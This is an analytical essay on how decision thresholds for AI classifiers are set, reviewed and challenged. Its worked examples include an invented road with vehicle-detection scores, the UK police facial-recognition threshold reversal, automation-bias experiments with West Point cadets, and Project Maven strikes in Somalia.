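Human checking gives the lowest expected loss when p, the probability that a case is positive, lies between r / C_FN and 1 − r / C_FP. Here r is the loss from a check, C_FN the loss from a miss and C_FP the loss from a false positive. If a miss has a loss of 1, a false positive 19 and a check 0.05, people should check every case with p between 0.05 and 0.997.

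In *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, Muric and Minton (2026) start from a fixed number of human checks and look for the best pair of thresholds. If false positives and false negatives are equally bad, reviewers should get the cases scored closest to 0.5, where the software is least certain. In simulations with 10,000 cases, additional checks helped less and less. The F1 score (a combined measure of precision and the share of true cases found) could reach about 0.93 once reviewers had seen a fifth of the cases. The US Air Force Research Laboratory sponsored the work, but its examples are civilian, such as fraud detection and matching duplicate records. Muric and Minton also assume perfect reviewers and leave reviewer error for later research.

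Reviewer error narrows the range in which a check is worthwhile. With the error rates from the table above, the expected loss from a check becomes 0.05 + (1 − p) × 0.10 × 19 + p × 0.05. The upper threshold falls only from 0.997 to 0.994, but the lower one rises from 0.05 to 0.68. Below 0.68 it's better not to check, because wrongly accepting ordinary vehicles would do more harm than finding launchers would do good. This assumes that an accepted vehicle gets no further check before a strike. An officer who sets a low threshold "because somebody will check" is therefore relying on that person's error rate, which a unit could measure by mixing vehicles it has already identified into the queue.

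Automatic rejection is already routine in targeting. At a threshold of 0.60, the software discards 867 of the 1,000 vehicles on the road, and few people would call that a lethal decision by a machine. Automatic acceptance is disputed because, if it leads to a strike, nobody has judged the individual case. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* notes that automated air defences can complete an engagement without human intervention, but only within narrow limits that people set in advance. The best reason for allowing this in air defence is that an incoming missile may leave no time for a human check.

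That reason rarely applies to a building or a parked truck, and an upper threshold is also hard to test. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 3 in 1,000 flags above it are wrong, testers would need about 1,000 such flags with no errors, and few units will ever have that many confirmed cases. An army can also end up with an upper threshold it never approved if reviewers accept everything above a certain score after a glance, much as +972's sources described the check on Lavender's names.

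### Twenty seconds or ten minutes

Unless the number of analysts changes, a threshold that produces more cases leaves them less time for each one, so they can't check it as well. One analyst spending 20 seconds on each case could check 1,000 cases in less than six hours. At ten minutes each, the same work would take about 167 hours, or about 21 eight-hour shifts.

Suppose one analyst has two hours to check the flagged vehicles on the invented road. A threshold of 0.90 leaves six minutes for each flag, 0.80 leaves just under two minutes, and 0.60 leaves only 54 seconds. If the analyst wrongly accepts 5% of ordinary vehicles with six minutes but 20% with 54 seconds, lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.60 raises the expected number of wrong acceptances from 0.5 to 23. Some of the increase comes from vehicles that already scored above 0.90 and are now checked less accurately.

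Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards, according to the journalist Katrina Manson in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). If a headquarters had 80 analyst-hours a day to check targets and ran Maven at full capacity, the time per target would fall from almost five minutes to 58 seconds. Manson also describes an army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea why the software had flagged each target. This is one person's experience, and the capacity figures don't measure how many targets people approve.

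A high number of strikes doesn't prove that the checks were superficial, either. Task & Purpose reports a sworn statement by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, that US forces used AI to hit 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours, or about one every three minutes. Seven analysts working 12-hour shifts could have spent ten minutes checking each target in those four days, since 2,000 such checks take 333 hours. The statement doesn't establish that anyone did this, and the analysts may also have had to spend time rejecting many other candidates.

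### Do people defer to the machine?

Psychologists call relying too much on a machine's advice *automation bias*, and rejecting its advice even when it is good *algorithm aversion*. The main line of experiments in a national-security setting began with Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), which tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. It found that automation bias depended on people's background in AI, and that a little knowledge could make people overconfident in the machine. Only 25 of the 9,000 correctly answered both of the study's factual questions about AI.

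In May 2025 the same experiment went to the US Military Academy at West Point, as Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, report. It worked as follows:

1. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an adversary's by the taper of the wing, the shape of the wing tip and the shape of the tail. They practised on five pictures.
2. They then classified ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each.
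3. After most answers they received advice from either an AI or a human analyst. A message said that the adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or was still in testing.
4. They could keep their answer or change it. Chance determined whether the advice was right.

The researchers compared 236 cadets with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from the earlier survey. These are the main results:

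| | Cadets | General public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of all easy trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of switching when the AI advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice, as a share of all easy trials with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Changed their answer after advice from a well-tested adviser | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed their answer after advice from an adviser still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

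The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to make a mistake by following the machine, which is good evidence against the idea that soldiers approve whatever appears on the screen. Their rate was 8.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.4% to 12.1%. At that rate, reviewers would wrongly accept about nine of the 114 false positives on the invented road.

The 44% is probably not strong evidence of distrust, because it seems to include trials in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. The cadets had 1,180 easy trials in total, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, which gives about 524 trials with advice. The 44.4% is a share of 516 trials, which is close to that total. If the trials with agreement were included, many cadets who "rejected" correct advice were already right and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues warn that their measure can't separate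 distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own answer.

Too little trust in a system can also be deadly. By one account, the combat system of the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner in 1988, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down. Surveys also find that officers and troops do not trust AI blindly. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) found that service members doubted the merits of teaming up with AI in a hypothetical war. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) found that the trust of officers at US war colleges depended on a mix of technical, operational and oversight considerations. These are stated attitudes, though, and a tired analyst may behave differently.

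The West Point task also favoured human judgment more than most targeting work does. The cadets recorded an answer before they saw any advice, whereas an analyst using Maven starts with a yellow box already on the screen. The cadets took a median of 12 minutes, so the study can't show what happens after months of use. Defense One (2026) describes research at Wharton, a business school, in which users of language models spent less and less time scrutinising the results. Half the advice the cadets received was also wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. The remaining errors of a good model could therefore be harder to catch.

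The cadets relied more on the adviser described as "well-tested", even though it was wrong just as often as the other one. This suggests that telling people how well a system has performed in tests affects how much they rely on it, whether or not the system is more accurate. A vendor's brochure could have the same effect.

The wording of the question may also affect an analyst's judgment. ScienceBlog reports on research by Jeffrey Friedman in which national-security officials tended to confirm whatever possibility he put to them. When they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. An analyst reviewing a queue of flagged vehicles is in effect asked "is this a launcher?" over and over. Asking "is this an ordinary truck?" for half the vehicles would show how much the wording affects the answers. In Friedman's research, two minutes of training on earlier participants'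 overconfidence made a measurable difference, so part of the problem may be easy to reduce.

Human checking can fail even when analysts are not biased. If procedure requires them to treat a flag as an order, they will approve it however sceptical they are. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that Lavender's operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. If they are right, the threshold mattered even more than those reports implied.

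### The hearing of 16 September 2026

The speed of AI targeting was the main worry at a congressional hearing in Washington in September. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's official page for the hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, lists five witnesses, none from the Pentagon. Military Times reports that Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She doubted that one person supervising several systems could recognise a wrong recommendation in time, and said that AI in Ukraine had cut the time for some decisions from hours to minutes. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA said that the shortened process makes it hard to tell whether anyone exercised real judgment before a strike.

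Her point is partly about records, and better ones would help. A log that contains only "approved" doesn't show whether the analyst spent 20 seconds or ten minutes on the case. Software could record how long the analyst had the case open and which evidence they looked at, although they might not have been working on it the whole time.

Other witnesses qualified the criticism. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment said that AI can also help verify intelligence and detect changes in imagery. He pointed out that if commanders have decided to accept a certain level of civilian harm, the machine works within a framework that people chose. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, thought the debate should focus less on how autonomous a system is and more on whether it relies on statistical inference, how it fails in a particular environment and whether anyone can audit its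 decisions. He said that statistical systems can give very different outputs after small changes in the input, so a reviewer used to the errors of older software may not recognise the new ones.

Faster software doesn't have to make human checks worse. If it cuts a search from an hour to five minutes and the deadline stays the same, analysts gain 55 minutes for checking, though commanders may use up that time by asking for more targets. War on the Rocks argues that Western militaries are unlikely to be able to keep their present form of oversight at machine speed, and that allied governments should agree now on which judgments must remain human.

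Feldstein also asked how far the Pentagon was verifying the accuracy of its thousands of strikes. Without data from such checks, nobody can calculate the reviewers' error rate, and the argument from human control depends on that rate. Klasing proposed that the Pentagon's annual report on civilian casualties should state whether AI was involved. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) set out questions for lawmakers to ask defence officials about AI targeting and the protection of civilians.

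### Changing how people check a case

One proposal is to hide the software's confidence figure until the analyst has recorded a judgment. The unit then has two opinions that are closer to independent, and can send cases where they disagree to a second person. But an analyst who sees only flagged vehicles still knows that each one scored above the threshold. Mixing in some vehicles that scored just below the threshold would weaken that clue. At a threshold of 0.90 on the invented road, it would also recover some of the missed launchers.

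Permanently hiding the AI's confidence figure would probably be a mistake. *Engaging with AI* (2025), a civilian experiment, found that showing people the figure helped them follow the AI when it was right and resist it when it was wrong. That works only if the figure reflects how often the AI is right. Burak Oktenli's *Military AI* argues that software should never show confidence without also showing the conditions its developers tested it in and whether the present case falls within them. For the truck that scored 0.84, the most useful message would be "On this road, 14% of vehicles with similar scores are launchers." Somebody would still have to set another threshold, for how unusual a case must be before the software reports it as outside the tested range.

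Requiring a written reason slows down reflexive approval and leaves a record that others can examine. But one extra minute for each of 1,000 cases adds almost 17 hours, and people under pressure will soon copy and paste phrases like "consistent with known launcher activity". The rule has to cover both approvals and rejections, because if only one requires a reason, a tired analyst has an incentive to choose the other. A stricter rule would require at least one piece of evidence that the software didn't use. "Listed as military in the database" would then not count as a reason, and in the Minab case that might have led someone to look for other evidence.

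New evidence probably helps a human checker more than a better display does. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), radiologists diagnosed chest X-rays. Seeing the AI's predictions didn't improve their performance on average, but background information about the patient did. Kahn and colleagues similarly conclude from Romeo and Conti's research review, *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (2025), that the designs that work best make people engage critically with the machine's output and verify it independently.

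Separating the person who finds a target from the person who approves it helps for the same reason, but only if the approver actually rechecks the target. At a threshold of 0.60, the first analyst in the table wrongly accepts about 11 ordinary vehicles. A second analyst with the same error rates but independent mistakes would accept about one of those 11 and wrongly reject one more launcher. If the second analyst trusts the first and approves everything, all 11 remain. At Minab, several kinds of specialists reviewed the target without correcting the old label. Santoro (2026) argues in *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed* that a person consulting the same database would have made the same error without any AI.

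These remedies also reduce the number of flags analysts can check. If they raise the average check from one minute to three, an analyst with two hours gets through 40 flags instead of 120. The unit in the invented road example then has to find more analysts or raise its threshold to between 0.80 and 0.90, where it will miss between four and ten launchers.

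## How to review a threshold already in use

A review checks whether the 0.80 threshold still suits the road, the model and the analysts. Staff gather evidence, try other thresholds on past cases, take the results to someone who can decide whether to change the threshold, and later check the effects of that decision. Most of this is routine office work, but gathering the evidence is hard because organisations seldom investigate cases that their software didn't flag.

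### What should set off a review

Six kinds of event should oblige the owner of a threshold to look at it again. On the invented road, with the threshold at 0.80, they might be:

| Trigger | Example |
|---|---|
| Date | Six months have passed since the last review |
| Model update | A new version gives the same vehicles higher scores |
| New theatre | The unit moves to a region with different traffic |
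| Changed base rate | Intelligence staff halve their estimate of the number of launchers |
| Incident | A strike kills a farmer, or a vehicle that the software filmed and ignored fires rockets |
| Overrides | Analysts reject a much larger or smaller share of flags than usual |

A fixed date is useful because it works even when nobody has noticed a problem. Staff can also calculate the date. Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, propose this for a different kind of decision, which jobs a bank should automate. They estimate how fast each risk score drifts and schedule a new review for when the decision would flip. In their example, a score of 0.62 rises by 0.05 a year towards a limit of 0.70. They project scores one, three and five years ahead, find 0.77 at three years and set the review for then. But by their own figures the score passes the limit after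 about 19 months, so that review would come more than a year late. (They also want a quarterly look at automated jobs, which would probably catch it.)

The same arithmetic works for the road if somebody repeats it for each month. Suppose the commander wants at least one flag in five (20%) to be correct, and the number of launchers starts at 20 and falls by two a month. Precision drops from 25% to 21% after two months and to 19% after three, so the review should take place in the second month.

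Either a rise or a fall in the override rate can signal a problem. At the error rates in the invented example above, analysts would reject about 69% of the flags at a threshold of 0.80. If they start rejecting 85%, the model may be flagging more ordinary trucks. If the rate falls to 40%, there could be more launchers on the road, or tired analysts could be approving flags without checking them properly. A unit that reacts only to rising overrides would mistake a fall caused by fatigue for an improvement.

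American rules seem weakest on reviews triggered by incidents. Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, argues that no rule requires the Pentagon to pause, commission an independent audit and account publicly after grave civilian harm. Requiring a complete pause every time would be hard to defend, because troops under rocket fire can't wait for an audit and an enemy who knew the rule might stage an incident. A narrower rule would keep the software running but require new evidence from another source for every target of the same kind until the review is finished. Serious failures to flag a real threat should also trigger a review. If only wrongful strikes do, each review will start with a reason to raise the threshold and none to lower it.

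### Which deaths count as evidence?

For every case the software scored, reviewers need the score, the model version, the threshold in force that day, the analyst's decision and anything learned about the case afterwards. Those later findings are often missing, and where they exist, they depend on the standard of proof used.

US Africa Command (AFRICOM), which runs American operations in Somalia, accepts a report of civilian harm only if the evidence shows its forces were more likely than not responsible. According to UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link civilian deaths near Jamaame to US strikes*, the command confirmed strikes in the Jamaame area on 14 and 15 November 2025, but found that reports of 10 to 12 civilian deaths there did not meet this standard. A monitoring network led by the UN refugee agency counted 12 civilian deaths in the following three days, from ground fighting as well as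 air strikes, so it is unclear who was responsible for each death.

That standard amounts to a threshold of just over 50%, and it can hide a lot of harm. If ten reports each have a 40% chance of being true, about four are probably true, but the official count is zero. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that declared or likely American actions there have killed 91 to 167 civilians, while US forces have confirmed five deaths. The true figure is uncertain, but a review limited to confirmed deaths would have only five to examine. Reviewers should also look at the unconfirmed reports and record how strong each one is.

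Reviewing a threshold also requires staff to investigate incidents. The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War* relays reporting that the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence went from 40 staff to nine, and that those who remain say they may not investigate incidents such as the Minab strike.

### The misses nobody sees

Investigations of harm deal with false positives. Misses are harder to find because analysts spend their time on what the system flags. In the invented road example, with the threshold at 0.80, analysts check 64 flagged vehicles a day and find that 48 are ordinary. The 936 vehicles below the threshold go unchecked, and no record shows which four of them are launchers.

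Reviewers can use the checked flags to work out what a higher threshold would have done, because the log already records whether each vehicle it would have removed was correctly flagged. They can't work out the effect of a lower threshold, because nobody checked the vehicles it would have added. Reviewers who rely only on this log will find plenty of false positives and no misses, so they will tend to recommend raising the threshold whether or not that is right.

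The remedy is to check some of the vehicles below the threshold. A plain random sample is inefficient, since 100 vehicles drawn from the 936 would have a 64% chance of containing no launcher at all. It works better to sample by score. On this road, 69 vehicles score between 0.60 and 0.80, and three of the four missed launchers are among them. A unit could proceed like this:

1. Each day, analysts check 23 of the 69 vehicles just below the threshold and 30 of the 867 with lower scores. At two minutes per clip, this takes under two hours.
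2. In a month they would find about 30 launchers in the first group. They checked a third of that group, so each launcher they found stands for three, which makes 90.
3. They would find about one launcher in the second group, where each one stands for 29.
4. The total is about 120 missed launchers a month, or four a day.

The second group contributes the least certain part of the estimate, because finding zero or two launchers instead of one would change the total by 29. Leaving it out would still be a mistake, because if the enemy adopts a new disguise that the model doesn't recognise, launchers using it will score 0.10, and analysts who sample only near the threshold will never see them.

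Checking a sample works only if the reviewer can tell what each object was, and an analyst watching the same video may also mistake a launcher for a truck. Testers can avoid this problem by using cases with known answers, for example by driving captured launchers down the road. Staff can also trace a launcher back through stored video after a rocket attack and look up the score it received. This second method takes little effort, but it finds only launchers that fired.

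Sampling is more troubling when the software scores people. To look for militants the software missed, an agency has to examine the lives of people with low scores, against whom it has hardly any evidence. It could reduce the intrusion, though not eliminate it, by checking only records it already holds and deleting its notes afterwards.

### A police threshold that rose for a month

The most informative public example of a reviewed threshold comes from British policing. The review's figures became public, which seems never to have happened with a comparable military review.

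British police forces search the Police National Database with a picture of a suspect, often from a security camera. The software scores how closely the face resembles each of more than 19 million custody photos and returns the best matches above a threshold. A trained operator compares the faces before an investigator receives anything. Forces in England and Wales ran 252,798 such searches in 2024, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office.

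In September 2024 police chiefs learned that a review by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, had found that police facial recognition software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for pictures of women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. According to National Police Chiefs' Council documents reported by Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, the council then ordered a higher threshold, at which the bias was much smaller. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer "investigative leads", and the police reversed the decision the following month.

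The public learned of the bias more than a year later, in December 2025, when the Home Office, the interior ministry, published NPL test results. Black women had the highest false positive rate, 9.9% at a threshold of 0.8. At certain settings, their rate was almost 100 times that of white women. If that ratio holds at 0.8, about 99 of every 1,000 searches for Black women whose photos are not in the database would return someone else, compared with about one in 1,000 for white women. An average over all searches would hide this difference, so a review has to break down error rates by group.

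### What 56% and 14% measure

In every 1,000 searches, 420 that used to return a possible match no longer did. The forces took this as a measure of what they had lost, but a possible match can be the wrong person. Two invented versions of the same change fit the published percentages equally well:

| Per 1,000 searches | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Returned a possible match at the lower threshold | 560 | 560 |
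| Of these, included the right person | 150 | 450 |
| Returned a possible match at the higher threshold | 140 | 140 |
| Of these, included the right person | 135 | 138 |
| **Right people lost** | **15** | **312** |
| **Searches with only wrong people avoided** | **405** | **108** |

The higher threshold is an obvious improvement in version A, but in version B it ruins a tool that was finding hundreds of suspects. The percentages don't show which version applies, and by counting leads the forces treated every wrong match as a benefit. The figures also leave out changes within a search. A search that used to return ten faces and now returns two is counted as a possible match both times.

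NPL also found that, at the setting the police use, the software returned the right person in more than 99% of test searches where that person's photo was in the database, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. The laboratory could measure misses because it knew the right answer to each search in advance. To find out how many correct matches the forces lost at the higher threshold, a reviewer needs the same percentage for that threshold, preferably measured on the blurred pictures that detectives actually submit.

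The police could have measured this themselves by taking 1,000 past searches in which a court later established who was in the picture, running them again at both thresholds and counting how often the right person appeared. The cases would have to be ones that detectives solved through fingerprints or witnesses, because cases that the software helped to solve at the old threshold would make that threshold look better than it was. Nothing in Wilding and Boffey's account suggests that anybody ran such a test before raising the threshold or before lowering it again.

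The forces' complaint may still have been justified. Failing to identify a violent offender does harm, and operators reject many wrong matches. As of November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, although nobody knows how many people they questioned by mistake. But Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, called convenience "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights". The police could also have kept the lower threshold and had a second operator check every weak match, or tried a setting in between.

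Britain's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), took no part in this. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (5 December 2025), its deputy commissioner said the office had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. She called this disappointing and asked the Home Office for urgent clarity.

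POST reports that facial recognition was implicated in the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026. A government consultation on a new legal framework for the technology, which closed in February, proposed a single oversight body that could set scientific standards and investigate misuse. The Home Office had bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia and expected it to enter service during 2026. The Home Office's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Idemia facial recognition algorithm* (2025) promises to base the algorithm's settings on test evidence and to monitor them in use. But it leaves later changes to the police "as a matter of operational policy", so they could still lower a threshold because of complaints about leads.

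### How far can the threshold move?

Once reviewers have checked cases from both sides of the threshold, they can apply several alternative thresholds to the logged cases and count the errors at each one. They should also test how far the threshold can move before decisions change, which is called *sensitivity testing*. If thresholds of 0.75 and 0.85 produce almost the same list, the exact value hardly matters and the review can be short.

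On the invented road, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 removes 44 of the 64 flags, or between four and five for each increase of 0.01. If dust on the lens lowered every score by 0.02, the unit would lose about nine flags, or one in seven, even though nobody had changed the threshold.

Biometric Update reports that the Idemia algorithm, by contrast, found the right person every time in NPL's tests and returned no wrong ones, for every demographic group, at all thresholds between 3052 and 3981. The choice of threshold within that range made no difference in the test. Real pictures are often worse than test pictures, so the range without errors is probably narrower in use. The old algorithm's threshold was 0.8, so the police can't carry a setting over from one product to another.

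Reviewers can also vary how many false positives they treat as equal to one missed launcher. As calculated earlier, 0.80 is the best of the three thresholds on the road if that number is between roughly 6 and 22. If everyone consulted gives a figure within that range, the threshold can stay. If the answers run from 15 to 40, more testing won't resolve the disagreement, and the commander has to decide whose judgement to use.

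Two recent preprints propose making such tests routine, though neither proposal has been tried on military targeting. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues report that in three of four typical bank jobs, their decision whether to automate stayed the same when they raised their limits by at least 14%. A review needs to test lower limits too. Under their limit of 0.70, a job with a risk score of 0.61 passes however far the limit rises, but fails once the limit drops by about 13%. Even a decision that stays the same in both directions can be a bad one, because moving the limit up and down doesn't show whether 0.70 was a sensible starting point.

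Alsayed (2026), in *Operational AI Deployment Assurance*, suggests marking out "Threshold Stability Zones" and tying instability to defined steps, such as restricting a system or referring it to someone more senior. He tried the idea on facial recognition. His main complaint is that organisations measure problems but aren't obliged to act on them, which fits the British case well. The police measured the bias and acted on it, but apparently nothing prevented them from undoing that action a month later.

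### Making the decision last

The person who approved the threshold, or a successor, then decides whether to keep it, change it or restrict what the software may be used for. A decision to keep it needs written reasons too, because otherwise the next reviewer can't tell whether someone chose to keep it at 0.80 or nobody reconsidered it.

Whoever makes the decision should also state in advance what would reverse it. The police council could have written: "We will return to the old threshold if the new one loses more than 5% of known offenders in a test on solved cases." Forces would still have complained about having fewer leads, but the complaint would have prompted a test. It also helps to run a trial for a week or two, in which the software applies both thresholds and records where the results differ while analysts keep working with the old list.

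After the change, staff repeat the same measurements, including the sample below the threshold. They should expect the results to shift somewhat by chance alone. An American campaign in Somalia shows why they also need to record whatever else changed at the same time.

### Maven in Somalia

In November 2026 Shabibi published an analysis, with the monitoring group Airwars, of what happened in Somalia after the US military introduced Project Maven's vision software there. According to Katrina Manson's book on the project, Maven arrived at Baledogle airbase in December 2017. The analysis compares alleged American strikes in the two years before that date with those in the two years after it. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) relays the figures:

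| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Civilian deaths per strike (calculated from the rows above) | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in deaths came with the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than in the earlier period. The other 19 of the 54 additional deaths reflect a higher rate of deaths per strike.

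The higher rate may be partly chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. With so few strikes, a gap of that size could easily appear even if the risk per strike had stayed the same. Researchers would need nearly 700 strikes in each period to reliably detect a real difference that large. Oladipo (2026), in *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*, counts 144 strikes in the first year of Trump's second term, and at that pace 700 would take almost five years.

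The rules for strikes changed at about the same time as the software. In 2017 President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, strikes there had to meet the "near certainty" standard described earlier. The administration loosened this standard, let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have produced more strikes and more deaths per strike even without Maven.

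The counts also depend on who reported what. Airwars compiles them from AFRICOM's statements, news reports, social media and military documents, according to The Intercept (2020). In *Appendix A* (2023), a tally based on Airwars data, AFRICOM had claimed 245 of 329 likely American strikes. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* calls the data an important source but warns that broad criteria can attribute other countries' strikes to the United States. If local reporters paid more attention after 2017, that alone would have raised the number of recorded deaths.

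Manson writes that the first generation of Maven models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in new terrain, and at times less than 10%. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone video from there. Maven's integration lead told her that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than other American wars of the time. This suggests that officials tolerated more errors there, but it doesn't establish how many occurred.

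Shabibi acknowledges the other causes and considers it almost impossible to establish the AI's role, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. He concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm. This is a fair conclusion from the public record, and it counts against Palantir's statement to him that Maven is critical to protecting civilians. But without more data, critics can't show that Maven increased harm either.

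Linking the deaths to a threshold would be harder. Nobody has published the threshold that Maven used in Somalia or said whether it changed during those two years. A researcher would need to know, for each strike, whether it began with a Maven detection, what the score and the threshold were, which rules of engagement applied and what other intelligence the commander had. The fairest test would compare strikes with and without a Maven detection in the same months and under the same rules. Even then, commanders might have relied on Maven mainly where targets were hardest to identify, which would make it look worse than it was. Introducing the software at one base while a similar base waited would have avoided much of this problem. To isolate the threshold's effect, the military would have had to change the threshold at one base and keep everything else the same.

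Future reviews of the Somali campaign may have even less evidence to use. Oladipo reports that AFRICOM has stopped giving reporters casualty estimates while it finalises a policy. The command says the pause is temporary.

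## How a threshold could be challenged

A challenge to a threshold starts with someone other than its owner, such as an analyst who keeps seeing the same false alarm, an ally, or the survivor of a strike, whereas in a review the owner decides what to examine. *Contestability* is a challenger's practical ability to question the threshold and get a reasoned answer.

### One flag or the setting behind it

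On the invented road, with the threshold at 0.80, an analyst who never makes a mistake rejects flags on 48 ordinary vehicles a day. Her rejections don't change the threshold, so after a month and 1,440 rejections, the software still flags another 48 the next day. Wei and Shu define contestability for single outputs, as the ability of authorised personnel to reject or override them without disrupting the workflow. This protects drivers if the analyst judges their vehicles correctly, but it doesn't help her catch a launcher that scored 0.79, because the software never flagged it.

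The US Supreme Court made a similar distinction in two cases about property in Denver. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), it held that property owners had a right to a hearing on each one's share of the cost of paving a street. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), it denied a hearing to an owner who objected when officials raised the valuation of all taxable property in the city by 40%. Justice Holmes reasoned that when a rule affects everyone, people are protected by their power over those who make it. A threshold is also a general rule, but drivers near a front line have no such power over a foreign headquarters.

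The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 usually requires US federal agencies to publish a proposed rule, take comments and explain the result, and to let interested people petition to change a rule. The Act exempts military functions from these requirements and keeps courts from reviewing "military authority exercised in the field in time of war".

Software can hide rules from the people who would object to them. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the legal scholar Danielle Citron described a benefits system in Colorado whose programmers had built in more than 900 incorrect rules. Correcting one family's payment left the faulty rule in place for the next family.

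In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can be an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. The ruling makes it harder for the producer of a score to argue that only the user makes a decision. Someone flagged by a military system in a war zone couldn't rely on the ruling, though, because EU data-protection law doesn't cover national security.

Research on contestable algorithms comes mostly from civilian settings. Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm (2020) argued that patients who want to contest an AI diagnosis need to know what data the system used, how it may be biased, how well it performs and how it shares the work with doctors. Kars Alfrink and colleagues (2022) added that outsiders need tools to examine the whole system, besides a way to appeal single decisions. Applied to a threshold, these ideas and administrative law suggest five conditions:

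- Knowledge: the challenger knows that the threshold exists.
- Recorded reasons: otherwise she has to guess whether 0.80 reflects a cost ratio, a shortage of analysts or a factory default.
- Standing: she has a recognised right to object, without first having to prove that 0.80 is wrong.
- A body that can change the value: an officer who agrees with her but lacks the contractual right to alter the software can't help.
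- A deadline: an answer that arrives after the unit has left the road is useless.

British police forces met most of these conditions when they got a facial recognition threshold lowered again within a month, but the people the software wrongly matched met none of them.

### Challengers inside the armed forces

Analysts are best placed to notice repeated errors, and they have challenged patterns across reports before. In 2015, more than 50 analysts at US Central Command backed complaints that superiors were changing intelligence to make the war against Islamic State look more successful. The Pentagon's inspector general took about a year and a half to report. He did not substantiate the most serious allegation, falsification, but recommended changes to how the command produced its analysis.

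American law also lets intelligence employees take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to judge whether it is credible. The agency's head then has seven days to pass it to Congress. But the law excludes differences of opinion on policy. An analyst's report that someone falsified test results would probably qualify, but her disagreement with a commander over whether a missed launcher is as bad as six false alarms or ten probably would not.

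In the Netherlands, a former employee of the civilian intelligence service AIVD reported that the service was running operations its director-general didn't know about. An internal AIVD note, *Aanbieding CTIVD rapport afhandeling melding misstand*, shows that an outside committee investigated the allegation and that the committee's public report was to go to parliament. This route is better suited to reporting suspected wrongdoing than to challenging a badly chosen threshold.

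Additional Protocol I requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders. An adviser can tell a commander that a strike would be unlawful, but the commander decides. The Cove proposes five questions for a legal officer who has thirty seconds to advise on a strike. They include whether evidence independent of the AI shows a lawful target, and where the data came from. None is about how often AI recommendations of that kind are wrong. An adviser who wants to challenge the threshold needs the test results and has to act days earlier. Challenging it may also take courage. In February 2025 Hegseth replaced the top uniformed lawyers of the US Army and Air Force, saying he did not want "roadblocks".

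A red team is assigned to look for weaknesses. After an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021, the Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant-General Sami Said, blamed confirmation bias among other errors. He recommended giving somebody in the strike cell the job of questioning the prevailing assumption. That person would challenge one strike at a time, but a red team could also test the threshold itself by driving decoys down a road and counting how many the system flags. It can examine only what its sponsor allows, however, and can't change the threshold.

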